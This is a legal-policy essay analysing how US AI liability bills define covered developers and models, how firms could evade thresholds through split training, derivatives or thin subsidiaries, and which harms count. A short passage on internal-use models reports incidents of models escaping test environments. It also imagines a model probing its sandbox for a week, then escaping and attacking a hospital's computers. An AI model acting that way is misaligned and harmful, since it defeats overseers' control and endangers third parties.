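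The ARCH Act's capability test also leaves a gap for specialised models. A model that only designs proteins might help to make a pathogen, yet it might not count as working in two domains of human cognitive activity. *California SB 53* (2025) and the RAISE Act would also miss it, because both cover only models trained on broad data for general use. Governor Newsom warned when he vetoed SB 1047 that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. SB 53 includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. If engineered pathogens are a main reason for the statute, the drafter should not require a model to be general-purpose.

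### No threshold

Rhode Island's 2026 bill H 8052 has no threshold for compute, cost, capability or company size. It covers anyone who trains an AI system or fine-tunes an existing model. The bill defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which is broad enough to include a spam filter.

The bill's broad definitions avoid many disputes. A victim doesn't have to reconstruct a training run, prices and chip speeds don't matter, and distilling a model doesn't exempt it. The bill is somewhat narrower than its definitions, though, because it still requires conduct that would be a tort or a crime if a person engaged in it, and few spam filters will ever meet that requirement.

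Many of the additional defendants could not pay. A start-up with $1 million in assets and a 10% yearly chance of causing a $50 million accident creates an expected harm of $5 million a year, but it expects to pay only $100,000, or 2% of that. The example developer would expect to pay the full $5 million for the same risk. Strict liability could bankrupt the start-up but would do little to make it careful or to compensate its victims. The argument that precautions are still being invented is also weaker for a small model built with well-understood methods. A bill without a threshold is reasonable if the aim is to compensate victims of everyday accidents, but it needs an insurance requirement.

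### Company size

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act sort firms by revenue as well as compute. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53 uses the same two categories. Most of the duties in both laws fall on large frontier developers, and neither law makes developers strictly liable for harm. The RAISE Act specifically denies private parties a right to sue over violations.

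These definitions changed substantially before enactment. SB 53's revenue threshold was $100 million until its sponsors raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The original RAISE Act had no revenue test. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the earlier version covered models that met the 10^26-operation and $100 million test, as well as distilled models that cost more than $5 million. It applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. CSIS thinks New York dropped the distillation clause because other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the clause wouldn't cover.

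Revenue is a poor test for a liability statute. A lab could raise billions from investors and train a very dangerous model without selling anything. A company's ability to pay damages depends on its assets and insurance, which may have little to do with last year's sales. SB 53 tests revenue every year because its duties recur, but a model may cause harm years after training, when its developer has grown or collapsed. A liability statute that used revenue would need to specify which year's revenue counts, and the safest rule would cover a developer that met the threshold at any time between training and the injury.

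This table applies the tests to four hypothetical firms. The last column shows what would happen if a liability statute used SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer.

| Firm | New York A 8833 | ARCH Act | Rhode Island H 8052 | SB 53's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example developer, if it used just over 10^26 operations at $1.40 a chip-hour and had $2 billion in revenue | Not covered | Covered if its model could cause a catastrophe | Covered | Covered |
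| A lab with a 10^27 model, rich investors and no revenue | Covered | Covered if its model could cause a catastrophe | Covered | Not covered |
| A start-up that distils a frontier model with 10^24 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A hospital that fine-tunes a small model to read scans | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |

The case for company size is stronger if size isn't measured by revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This suits how developers now work. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. A test based on a single training run would miss most of this activity.

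Bommasani and colleagues call generic company-level thresholds "generally undesirable", but they object mainly to customary measures such as headcount. Those measures could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model, and cover big companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. Spending on AI development would handle both cases better. Michigan's H.B. 4668 already uses a version of this measure, as CSIS explains. It applies to models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if the developer spent over $100 million on such computing in the previous twelve months. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly cost only $6 million, but the work that led to it seems to have cost far more.

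For a liability statute, a good test would combine compute with spending. It could cover any firm that, with its affiliates, has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has spent more than $100 million in any twelve months on computing to develop AI models. A covered firm would then be liable for all its general-purpose and high-risk models, whatever their size. Without the words "to develop", the test would also cover a bank that spends $100 million running someone else's chatbot. The test would still miss the start-up in the table, so a victim of the start-up's model would have to rely on negligence, or on a rule that makes the original developer pay.

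### Models that never leave the company

Some of the most worrying accidents could happen before a developer releases a model. A Cato Institute commentary refers to recent incidents in which models in internal use escaped their developers' testing environments. Whether a statute covers such a model can depend on small details of its wording.

The ARCH Act is better read as covering models the company never released, because its separate liability clause applies to all catastrophic harm "caused by a frontier AI model" and does not require release. But the act declares "the development, training, and release" of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, and a defence lawyer would argue that "and" requires all three, which would exclude unreleased models. A drafter can avoid this argument by writing "development, training, storage, internal use or release". SB 53 and the RAISE Act already define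 catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's storage and use of its own model, and require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A 8833 doesn't require release either, but it imposes strict liability only if the model's user could not reasonably have anticipated the harmful conduct. When a developer uses a model internally, the users are presumably its own staff. Suppose that engineers watch a model probe the limits of its test environment for a week, and then it escapes and attacks a hospital's computers. The developer could argue that strict liability doesn't apply because its staff should have anticipated the attack. The hospital would probably have a good negligence case, but a warning that the developer ignored shouldn't help it avoid strict liability. Adding "other than the developer or its employees" after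 "user" would fix this.

The compute test can also miss a model that is still being trained. A 8833 covers a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, so it wouldn't yet cover a model that escapes after 6 × 10^25 operations of a planned 10^27. The RAISE Act avoids this by defining a frontier developer to include anyone who has begun training and intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold.

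### Terms that the drafters forgot to define

H 8052 dropped its predecessor's definition of "covered model" but kept using the term. It appears in the two defences and in the definition of fine-tuning, which means adjusting the weights of "a trained covered model or covered model derivative". A company that fine-tunes a model could therefore argue that it isn't a developer, because no covered models exist under the bill. A victim could likewise argue that the defences never apply. A court might instead take the missing definition from the 2025 bill, which would be worse, because the largest developers would then have an absolute defence that small ones lacked. The obvious fix is to replace every "covered model or covered model derivative" with "artificial intelligence system", which H 8052 does define.

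The ARCH Act similarly uses "high-capability AI model" several times without defining it. Its numbered definitions skip from (3) to (5), so an earlier draft may well have included a definition. The act says that a model built for a single, well-defined task is not a high-capability AI model, presumably to protect narrow software. But the main liability clause applies to a "frontier AI model", so the exclusion may protect nobody. The clause on models with published weights also uses the undefined term, so their developers could argue that the clause doesn't apply to them. Replacing the term with "frontier AI model" throughout would fix both problems.

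## Stopping evasion through split training, derivative models and thin companies

Once a statute has a threshold, a developer can save money by rearranging its training runs, models or companies to stay below it. The example developer could save up to $27 million a year. Some of these rearrangements are cheap, and developers would make many of them anyway for engineering or tax reasons, so a clause aimed only at deliberate evasion will miss many cases.

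### Split training

Suppose the example developer needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model. It could stop twice, save the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), resume later and call the work three runs of 4 × 10^25. The finished model would be the same, but a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover it only if the statute added the three runs together.

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act defines a frontier developer as one that has conducted or directed "a training run using aggregate computational resources" above the threshold. A victim could argue that "aggregate" means adding the three runs together, but it more naturally means adding up the chips that work on one run, and the largest run here, at 4 × 10^25, is below the threshold. A company that has ever done one run above the threshold can't escape the Act by splitting later runs, but a newcomer could escape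 it by splitting every run from the start.

The EU's AI Act counts the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, as long as they happen before deployment. A statute with that wording and a threshold of 10^26 would cover the model, because the three runs add up to 1.2 × 10^26. But the developer could stay under the threshold by releasing the model after two runs, at 8 × 10^25, and doing the third as an update.

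The safest wording counts all the compute, whenever the developer uses it. The RAISE Act's rule on later changes does this, so the update would bring the total back to 1.2 × 10^26. A rule limited to the developer's own changes might still miss three sister companies that did one run each. The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), addressed this by defining a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". The Rhode Island and New York drafters copied its thresholds but left out that definition.

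They also left some doubt about what "trained using" more than 10^26 operations means. Pistillo and Villalobos think that SB 1047, which used the same words, would have ignored later fine-tuning if the starting model was below the threshold. A developer could then train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it with another 9 × 10^25 and stay outside the statute. A victim would have a good argument that the further work counts as training, because all three texts define fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or something derived from one. The statute could easily settle the question by saying so.

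Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it adds up to more than 15% of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning takes less than 1%, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, far too many for a regulator to follow. The 15% figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Because the error varies by about 1% anyway, they look for a drop of 2% before concluding that the model has improved. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up.

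This is a sensible rule for a regulator, but a court only has to examine the model that hurt somebody, and it can add up all the compute used to make it. The 15% rule would also miss some important changes, because, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, one technique can drastically improve performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

Splitting works much less well against a test based on yearly spending. At $2 a chip-hour, on chips that do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1.2 × 10^26 operations cost about $167 million, or $56 million for each of the three runs. Any two runs within twelve months would exceed a $100 million threshold. To stay under it, the developer would have to wait about a year between runs, and its model would be badly out of date by then.

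A developer can also divide the work between models by distilling one into another. Pistillo and Villalobos present one comparison in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and they cite other cases in which distillation cut compute by a factor of ten or more. They recommend that regulators allow for a reduction of up to a factor of ten when applying a compute threshold.

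This would be hard to use in court. Suppose a developer trains a student model with 2 × 10^25 operations. If distillation saved 60% of the compute, matching the model without distillation would have taken 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If it saved 90%, the figure would be 2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Each side would hire an expert to defend the estimate that favored it. It seems simpler to leave the compute figure unadjusted and treat the student as a derivative of its teacher, although this helps only if the teacher is itself a covered model.

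### Derivative models

Under Rhode Island's 2025 bill H 5224, someone who fine-tunes a covered model becomes the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. If the fine-tuning takes no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and costs no more than $1 million, the result is a "covered model derivative", and the original developer apparently remains liable for it. Exact copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software are also derivatives.

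A company might fine-tune a covered model with 5 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of about $7 million. The result would use too little computing to count as a new covered model and cost too much to count as a derivative. At $2 a chip-hour, $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 operations, while 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million. All fine-tuning that costs between $1 million and $42 million therefore falls into this gap.

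Rhode Island's drafters seem to have created this gap while adapting SB 1047. The California Legislature's final text covered a fine-tuned derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Rhode Island's version reversed the condition and lowered the figure, so it covers cheap fine-tuning but misses much of the more expensive kind.

| Fine-tuning of a covered model | SB 1047 | Rhode Island H 5224 |
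|---|---|---|
| 3.6 × 10^23 operations, $500,000 | Neither category | Derivative |
| 5 × 10^24 operations, $7 million | Neither category | Neither category |
| 1.5 × 10^25 operations, $21 million | Derivative | Neither category |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, $56 million | New covered model | New covered model |

If the $7 million model hurt someone in Rhode Island, the victim's lawyer would probably rely on the clause on copies "combined with other software". Almost every model in use is combined with some other software, if only a chat window, so the clause read literally covers this one. The developer would reply that this reading makes the $1 million limit pointless, because the software clause would cover the expensive fine-tunes that the limit excludes. Courts usually avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. The clause is also misnumbered as item (4) in a list that otherwise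 runs (i), (ii), (iii), apparently a leftover from SB 1047, whose list ran from (1) to (4).

The victim could argue instead that the fine-tuned model is still a covered model, since more than 10^26 operations went into its weights. A court might accept either argument, but the victim could not count on it.

A developer could even try to use the gap for its own flagship model. Developers normally fine-tune a model before releasing it. If the example developer spent $7 million on that stage and released only the fine-tuned version, it could argue that the released model was neither a covered model nor a derivative. A judge would probably reject this argument, but the developer would try it with $27 million a year at stake.

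New York Assembly bill A 8833 has no category for derivatives and imposes strict liability only for injuries caused by a covered model. But the text implies that a modified model stays covered, because the liability test refers to intermediaries that "fine-tuned, scaffolded, or otherwise modified the model", and those words would serve no purpose if modification ended coverage. Distilled models are harder to fit into either bill. Rhode Island's list of derivatives includes only copies, and a distilled model isn't a copy of its teacher.

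Rhode Island's 2026 bill, H 8052, has no tiers, which closes the gap, but it doesn't specify which developer is liable. It makes "developers" liable for injuries caused by "an artificial intelligence system" without requiring that they developed the system in question. A court would surely read in that requirement, but it would then have to decide whether the original developer, the company that fine-tuned the model or both should pay.

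The statute could stop these forms of evasion by defining a derivative as any model made by copying, fine-tuning, distilling, merging or otherwise modifying a covered model, whatever the compute or cost. It would also need to make the original developer liable for derivatives.

The ARCH Act comes close to this by making every frontier developer in the "chain of development" liable. The chain includes the developer of any base model from which the harmful model was derived, any developer that did material fine-tuning, and any developer that released the weights. A developer escapes liability only if its contribution was so remote that no reasonable factfinder could call it a proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to recognise. The company that did the $7 million fine-tune would not be liable under the act unless it was also a frontier developer, but the developer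 of the original model would be.

The chain of liability may be too long when a rival distils a model without permission. A rival can do this by sending the model huge numbers of questions through an ordinary paid account, and the act includes distillation whether or not the original developer agreed to it. Liability would give developers a reason to detect and block this. But the original developer has no say in what the rival trains its own model to do, or which safeguards it leaves out. A drafter could exempt developers that took reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised distillation, but this would bring a question about reasonable care back into a strict liability case.

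Another useful limit in SB 1047 excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the software's ability to cause the harm. Without a limit like this, developers may have to pay for accidents caused by software for which their model wrote only the error messages.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model, monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. The ARCH Act makes that developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any deployment of the weights, or from any model derived from them, if the harm occurs within five years of release.

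It isn't clear whether this clause adds liability or limits it. The act's general rule already makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm, with no five-year limit and no mention of foreseeability. The act also expressly includes companies that release weights in the chain of development. Someone injured in the seventh year would sue under the general rule, and the developer would argue that the specific clause overrides it. If the Future of Life Institute intended the five years as a limit, the act should state that the general rule doesn't apply to published weights.

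There is some case for a time limit, because an old model adds less danger once much better ones are available. But people can keep using published weights indefinitely. If a model stayed equally dangerous for ten years, the limit would free the developer from liability for half of the expected harm.

The main objection, which TechNet raised against H 8052, is that the developer of a free model would pay for harm from uses it can't control. TechNet adds that liability would discourage the sharing that has contributed to progress in AI, including AI safety. Less sharing would be a real loss, because outside researchers can examine a published model in ways that a paid service doesn't allow.

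Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, accepts that safety rules may substantially inhibit open-source development but thinks the danger justifies them. In Weil's view, developers should restrict access to a model unless they are confident that it can't cause enormous damage in the wrong hands. Weil also sees little sense in spending public money to compete with China while letting Chinese companies download some of the best American models. A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to give up control over it, including the ability to cut off a dangerous customer, and can't get that control back.

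Weil also argues that a system that does more good than harm should be profitable even if its developer pays for the harm. Ramakrishnan's objection, that developers capture only part of the benefit, is especially strong for open weights, since most of the benefit goes to people who download the model for free. Strict liability will probably prevent some worthwhile releases. That seems justified for models that could help someone kill thousands of people, but not for a small model whose worst likely accident would cost a few million dollars. Open-weight liability is therefore much easier to defend in the ARCH Act than in H 8052, which applies to free models of any size.

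### Thin companies

So far the example developer has kept its $20 billion where victims could reach it. Suppose it moves its models, and all three of its risks, into a subsidiary with $500 million.

| Yearly risk | Expected payment with $20 billion | Expected payment with $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a $50 million harm | $5 million | $5 million |
| 1% chance of a $2 billion harm | $20 million | $5 million |
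| 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion harm | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Total | $27 million | About $10 million |

The expected harm is still $125 million a year. A safety measure that halved the $2 billion risk used to save the company $10 million a year in expected payments, but now it saves only $2.5 million. The subsidiary needn't look like a sham. It may have raised hundreds of millions of dollars for training, but the money it spent on computing will be gone by the time of the accident.

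Using a thin subsidiary works because corporate law normally treats a subsidiary's debts as its own. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* reports that the Court in *Bestfoods* called it a "bedrock principle" that a parent isn't liable for its subsidiaries' acts. The usual exception is piercing the corporate veil, in which a court ignores the separation between the companies. Neither H 5224 nor A 8833 mentions affiliates, so a victim would have to rely on this exception.

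Firms in other dangerous industries have used thin companies for decades. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, by Hansmann and Kraakman, describes tobacco and hazardous waste firms that placed risky work in separate subsidiaries. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, by van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), reports that some shippers prepared to split their fleets into single-ship companies in 1990, when Congress was about to remove the effective limits on liability for oil spills. One Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so bear the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period came before the new law, so the law can't explain the whole increase.

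In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) ran a regression on the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980. They focused on hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which give a firm time to move the dangerous work elsewhere before anyone sues. According to Hansmann and Kraakman's summary, small firms formed noticeably faster in hazardous industries than the overall trend would suggest. This fits the idea that companies were avoiding liability, but it is weak evidence about subsidiaries in particular, because Ringleb and Wiggins did not separate subsidiaries of large companies from independent firms.

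*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2020) has much better evidence, because *Bestfoods* created something close to an experiment. The case concerned Superfund, the federal law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before the decision, some regional appeals courts made a parent pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or was able to control it. Others already used a narrower rule. The Supreme Court then adopted a narrow rule nationwide, under which a parent was liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where little changed. Their sample had 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each, and they controlled for differences between parents and between chemicals.

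Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic pollution into the ground than the others. They did 15% to 17% less pollution prevention through changes to equipment or chemical processes. Akey and Appel found no significant change in output, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

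The percentages won't carry over to AI, because chemical plants pollute routinely, whereas the worst AI harms would be rare and may exceed a subsidiary's assets thousands of times over. If anything, this gives a parent company a stronger reason to spend less on safety. But the study shows that parent companies respond to a fairly technical change in who pays.

Two studies suggest that liability also affects where companies place risky work. Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal examined 7,400 business sites belonging to 67 American chemical groups. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that groups based in states with strict environmental rules tended to place their dirtiest sites further down the corporate hierarchy, while groups from lenient states showed almost no such pattern. This association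 doesn't prove intent. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) compared toxic spills across American states from 1987 to 1995. They found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills, after accounting for states with worse spills being more likely to adopt it. They also found signs that riskier work had moved to small firms, although another version of the paper adds that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

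The evidence is mixed. *Liability and organizational choice* finds that oil companies contracted out less after the Exxon Valdez spill increased their liability. A contractor with few assets takes less care and has more accidents, and if the company that hired it bears some of the cost, hiring it no longer saves money. So a statute may not need to make every parent company liable for all the harm its subsidiaries cause, as long as parents can't be sure of escaping liability.

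### Clauses that reach the parent

The ARCH Act extends liability to any person that controls a frontier developer, or that the developer controls, "through day-to-day managerial authority" over developing, training, evaluating or releasing AI models. It also covers companies under common control of that kind. Passive investors, lenders, licensors and individual board members without such authority are exempt. If the example developer's executives decided when its subsidiary's models were ready for release, the developer would be liable and its expected payment would rise back to $27 million.

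But the parent would probably escape if it appointed the subsidiary's board, set its budget and collected its profits, but left daily decisions to the subsidiary's managers. This test is much closer to the narrow rule in *Bestfoods* than to the "ability to control" test that some courts used before it. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose when the narrow rule replaced the broad one. The exemption for licensors could also let the parent escape by keeping the rights to a model and licensing them to a thin subsidiary.

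SB 1047 would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliates jointly liable if they had designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure stood in the way of recovering damages, penalties or an injunction. This test doesn't depend on who runs the subsidiary day to day, so a hands-off parent could be liable. But purpose is hard to prove. The parent will have a memo explaining that it created the subsidiary for tax reasons, to attract investors or to give researchers independence, and some of this may be true. Since strict liability doesn't require victims to prove negligence, it shouldn't require them to prove that the company meant to avoid liability. The clause would be better if it kept only the condition that the structure prevents recovery.

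The U.S. Senate's AI LEAD Act instead lets courts hold the deployer liable, to the same extent as the developer would have been, if the developer isn't a party to the case because it is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. The deployer may then seek repayment from the developer, but would recover little if the developer is bankrupt. Large customers would therefore have a reason to inspect a developer's finances, or to insist on a guarantee from its parent company, before using its models. The rule also helps when American courts can't reach a foreign developer.

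Making the deployer liable doesn't help victims of a model that escapes during testing, before there is any outside deployer. Many deployers are also too small to pay. The bill has a drafting problem too. Suppose the developer is a $500 million subsidiary, in court over a $2 billion accident. It can't satisfy the likely judgment, so the court needn't dismiss the deployer. But the clause that makes the deployer liable doesn't seem to apply, because the subsidiary is a party to the case. The bill could fix this by making the deployer liable whenever the developer can't pay the judgment.

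For a strict liability statute, the parent seems a better target than the deployer, because it chose how much money to leave in the subsidiary. A simple clause would make a company liable if it owns a majority of the developer or can direct its decisions, whether or not it uses that power. Small shareholders would remain protected. The usual defence of limited liability is weak for parents. It holds that limited liability spares shareholders the expense of monitoring each company they invest in, and Akey and Appel note that parents get far less of this benefit. Hansmann and Kraakman would go further and make all shareholders pay their share of a company's tort damages. That would bring in more money after a trillion-dollar catastrophe, but it would change corporate law in general, which is more than an AI bill needs to take on.

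A parent clause also deals with dividends. As van 't Veld and colleagues argue, a company that might go bankrupt has good reason to pay its spare cash to shareholders before an accident happens. Paying it out removes the small offset that Beard identified, because money spent on care is then money that the shareholders would otherwise have kept. If the parent is liable anyway, moving cash up to it does not protect it from claims. An insurance requirement would also help, by making money available for claims whatever the company's assets.

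No affiliate clause covers a truly independent contractor. In 1973 Allied Chemical hired Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees, to make the pesticide Kepone. Pesticide dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped nearby traffic. Alberini and Austin recount that the company was fined $3.8 million but never paid, because by then it was worth $32. A frontier developer could try to use the same arrangement by paying a small independent lab to train a model to the developer's specifications. The ARCH Act partly addresses this by covering anyone who "conducted or directed" a large training run. Adding "commissioned or financed for its own use" would also cover a customer that specified and paid for the model but did not direct its training.

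## Choosing which harms count and who may sue

A covered developer is liable only if its model causes a harm that the statute recognises to someone who has a right to sue. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act applies only to "catastrophic harm", meaning at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries are counted over one event or a year of the developer's operations, and property damage over any twelve months. The Rhode Island and New York bills set no minimum, so one person with a broken arm could sue. But the 2025 texts protect only people who weren't using the model, a limit that Rhode Island's 2026 bill drops.

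### Should there be a minimum?

The Future of Life Institute defends its severity threshold by arguing that frontier AI can fail at a scale "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". A hospital can insure against a $2 million mistake, so it makes sense to worry about large harms first. The argument is strongest for harms that would ruin the victims but not the developer. In the running example, the $2 billion accident fits that description and accounts for $20 million of the $27 million expected payment.

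A threshold should also reduce the number of lawsuits, though probably by less than it seems. If the estimates that Shavell cites hold for AI, paying the victims of the $50 million accident their average of $5 million a year would cost at least another $5 million in legal and administrative expenses. But people who lose $50 million will usually sue for negligence anyway, and the trial will take longer because it includes a dispute over reasonable care. The threshold mostly keeps out claims too small to justify the expense of a negligence trial.

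The California Legislature's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's RAISE Act both count only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened harm on that scale, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Legislators and at least one developer are therefore used to such thresholds, though not as a trigger for damages. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports complaints that the draft lets technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. The numbers also have no scientific basis, and an earlier California Assembly analysis of SB 53 had 100 people where the final law has 50.

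For the example developer, a $1 billion threshold excludes only the $50 million accident and cuts the expected payment from $27 million to $22 million, ignoring other legal claims. The size of the cut depends heavily on the threshold, and a $3 billion threshold would reduce the expected payment to $2 million.

The statute adds no deterrence for accidents below the threshold. Suppose the developer could spend $1 million a year to halve the chance of the $50 million accident, which would reduce expected harm by $2.5 million a year. Without a threshold, the developer would buy the safety measure. With one, it would do so only if it expected a court to treat the measure as part of reasonable care.

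The jump in liability at the threshold also distorts which safety measures a developer will pay for. If an accident that would destroy $1.2 billion of property has a 1% chance of happening each year, a measure that cuts the damage to $900 million is worth $3 million a year to society. It is worth $12 million a year to the developer, because the smaller accident falls outside the statute. The developer would therefore pay up to four times what the measure is worth to society. But it would gain nothing under the statute from halving a 1% yearly chance of a $900 million accident, which would be worth $4.5 million a year to everyone else.

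A drafter could remove the jump by making the developer strictly liable only for the part of the harm above $1 billion. The example developer would then expect to pay $10 million for the $2 billion accident and $2 million for the trillion-dollar one, or $12 million in total. But the victims of the $2 billion accident could recover only half their losses under the statute and would have to prove negligence or a defect to get the rest.

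A high threshold also excludes smaller cases that can reveal larger risks. A $50 million accident may be the first public sign that a model's safeguards fail in a particular way, and a lawsuit can bring the developer's test records into court. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages for cases like this.

A $1 billion threshold seems much too high for a statute that already covers only large developers. With a $10 million threshold, the statute would cover all three of the example developer's risks and still exclude minor disputes. The case for a high threshold is stronger if the statute covers small firms or freely published models.

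### The sixtieth death

Suppose a developer's models cause sixty scattered deaths over several months, through wrong drug doses in some hospitals, an accident at a chemical plant, and chatbot conversations that end in suicide. The sixtieth victim's family has no claim under the ARCH Act. The family can still sue for negligence or product liability, because the act preserves those claims, but the Future of Life Institute (2026) itself warns that courts are unsure whether AI models are products. Its companion product liability bill would settle that question, so a state that adopts the ARCH Act's threshold has good reason to pass the companion bill too.

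The family could also wait. If the total reaches 100 within a twelve-month period that includes the sixtieth death, the developer becomes strictly liable for that death too. But the deadline for a negligence suit may pass in the meantime.

A family that doesn't wait instead risks having its strict liability claim barred. If it sues for negligence and loses, then sues again under strict liability, the developer will argue that nobody can sue twice over the same injury. The family will reply that its strict liability claim didn't exist at the time of the first suit, and the act doesn't settle which argument is right.

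It also leaves settlements in doubt. The developer would want to settle early with each family in return for a promise not to sue again. But the act overrides contrary terms in "a contract, terms of service, or user agreement", and a settlement is a contract. If families could take the money and sue again after the hundredth death, few developers would settle. The statute should provide that a new claim arises when the total reaches the threshold, that losing an earlier suit doesn't bar it, and that earlier payments reduce the award.

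Even then, someone has to prove the other 99 deaths. That is easy after an explosion, but scattered deaths could require 99 separate arguments about causation, some over cases the developer settled confidentially. New York will collect some of this information, because its RAISE Act requires frontier developers to report any death or bodily injury that results from losing control of a frontier model. However, the public can't get those reports through the state's records law, and the yearly summaries that start in 2028 will contain only anonymised totals. A statute with a cumulative threshold needs a public count of deaths. It could also make a court's finding that the developer caused one death binding on the developer in later cases.

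### Which incidents add up

The ARCH Act adds unrelated deaths together, since it counts the "cumulative operation of one or more AI models" from a single developer. A developer whose models cause nine deaths every month would therefore reach 100 within twelve months, though one whose models cause eight would not.

This rule depends on a developer's size as much as on its safety. A developer with a billion users would reach the threshold at one death a year per ten million users, while one with ten million users would reach it only at a rate a hundred times higher. A large developer might therefore be strictly liable in most years while a smaller, more careless rival escaped liability. A concern for total harm could justify this, but then it is hard to see why the deaths below 100 don't matter.

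If the aim is to cover catastrophes, the wording in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, "a single incident", comes closer. The term needs a definition, because a software update that kills one patient in each of 100 hospitals could count as one incident or 100. Defining it as "one event, or a series of events with the same underlying cause" would treat the update as one incident and keep the chemical plant separate from the suicides.

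The property clause doesn't repeat the words about "one or more AI models" from a single developer, and the definition begins with harm caused by "an AI model". A developer whose two models each destroyed $600 million of property in the same year could therefore argue that neither had exceeded $1 billion. It is also unclear whether deaths caused by versions that other firms fine-tuned count towards the original developer's total. Using the same counting rule for every kind of harm, and including derivatives, would fix both problems.

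The act also does not combine different kinds of harm. An accident could cause 99 deaths, 499 injuries and exactly $1 billion in property damage without meeting any of the numerical tests. If each death counted as $10 million and each injury as $2 million, the harm would total nearly $3 billion. A single dollar threshold, with fixed values for deaths and injuries, would be more consistent. However, putting a price on a death in a statute would invite more complaints like those Anthropic's draft received.

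### How one person suffers a catastrophe

The act gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm from a violation" of the liability section. Read literally, this wording could exclude individual victims, because no one person can suffer 100 deaths. A court would surely allow anyone who suffered part of the harm to sue, because the act expressly permits individual suits as well as class actions. "Violation" is also the wrong word, because the liability section prohibits nothing and makes developers pay for harm even when they have broken no rule.

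A harder question is which losses a victim can recover once the total passes the threshold. If a pathogen killed 120 people, made 300 others seriously ill and ruined $40 million of food, the deaths would meet the threshold, but the illnesses and the property damage would not. The sick would argue that the whole outbreak is one catastrophic harm, and the developer would argue that only the deaths count.

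A better version would read, "Any person who suffers injury or loss in an incident that meets a threshold in this Act may recover for that injury or loss, whether or not losses of that kind meet a threshold by themselves." The statute should also say that the estates and close relatives of people who die from the incident may sue. States already have wrongful death laws, but a court might decide that they don't apply to a new kind of claim.

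### Infrastructure, and limits by kind of danger

Critical infrastructure is the only part of the ARCH Act's definition without a numerical threshold. The act doesn't explain why, but a sensible explanation is that counting deaths or property damage would miss most of the harm from an outage. A day without electricity or card payments could cost a region hundreds of millions of dollars in lost business without killing anyone or breaking a machine.

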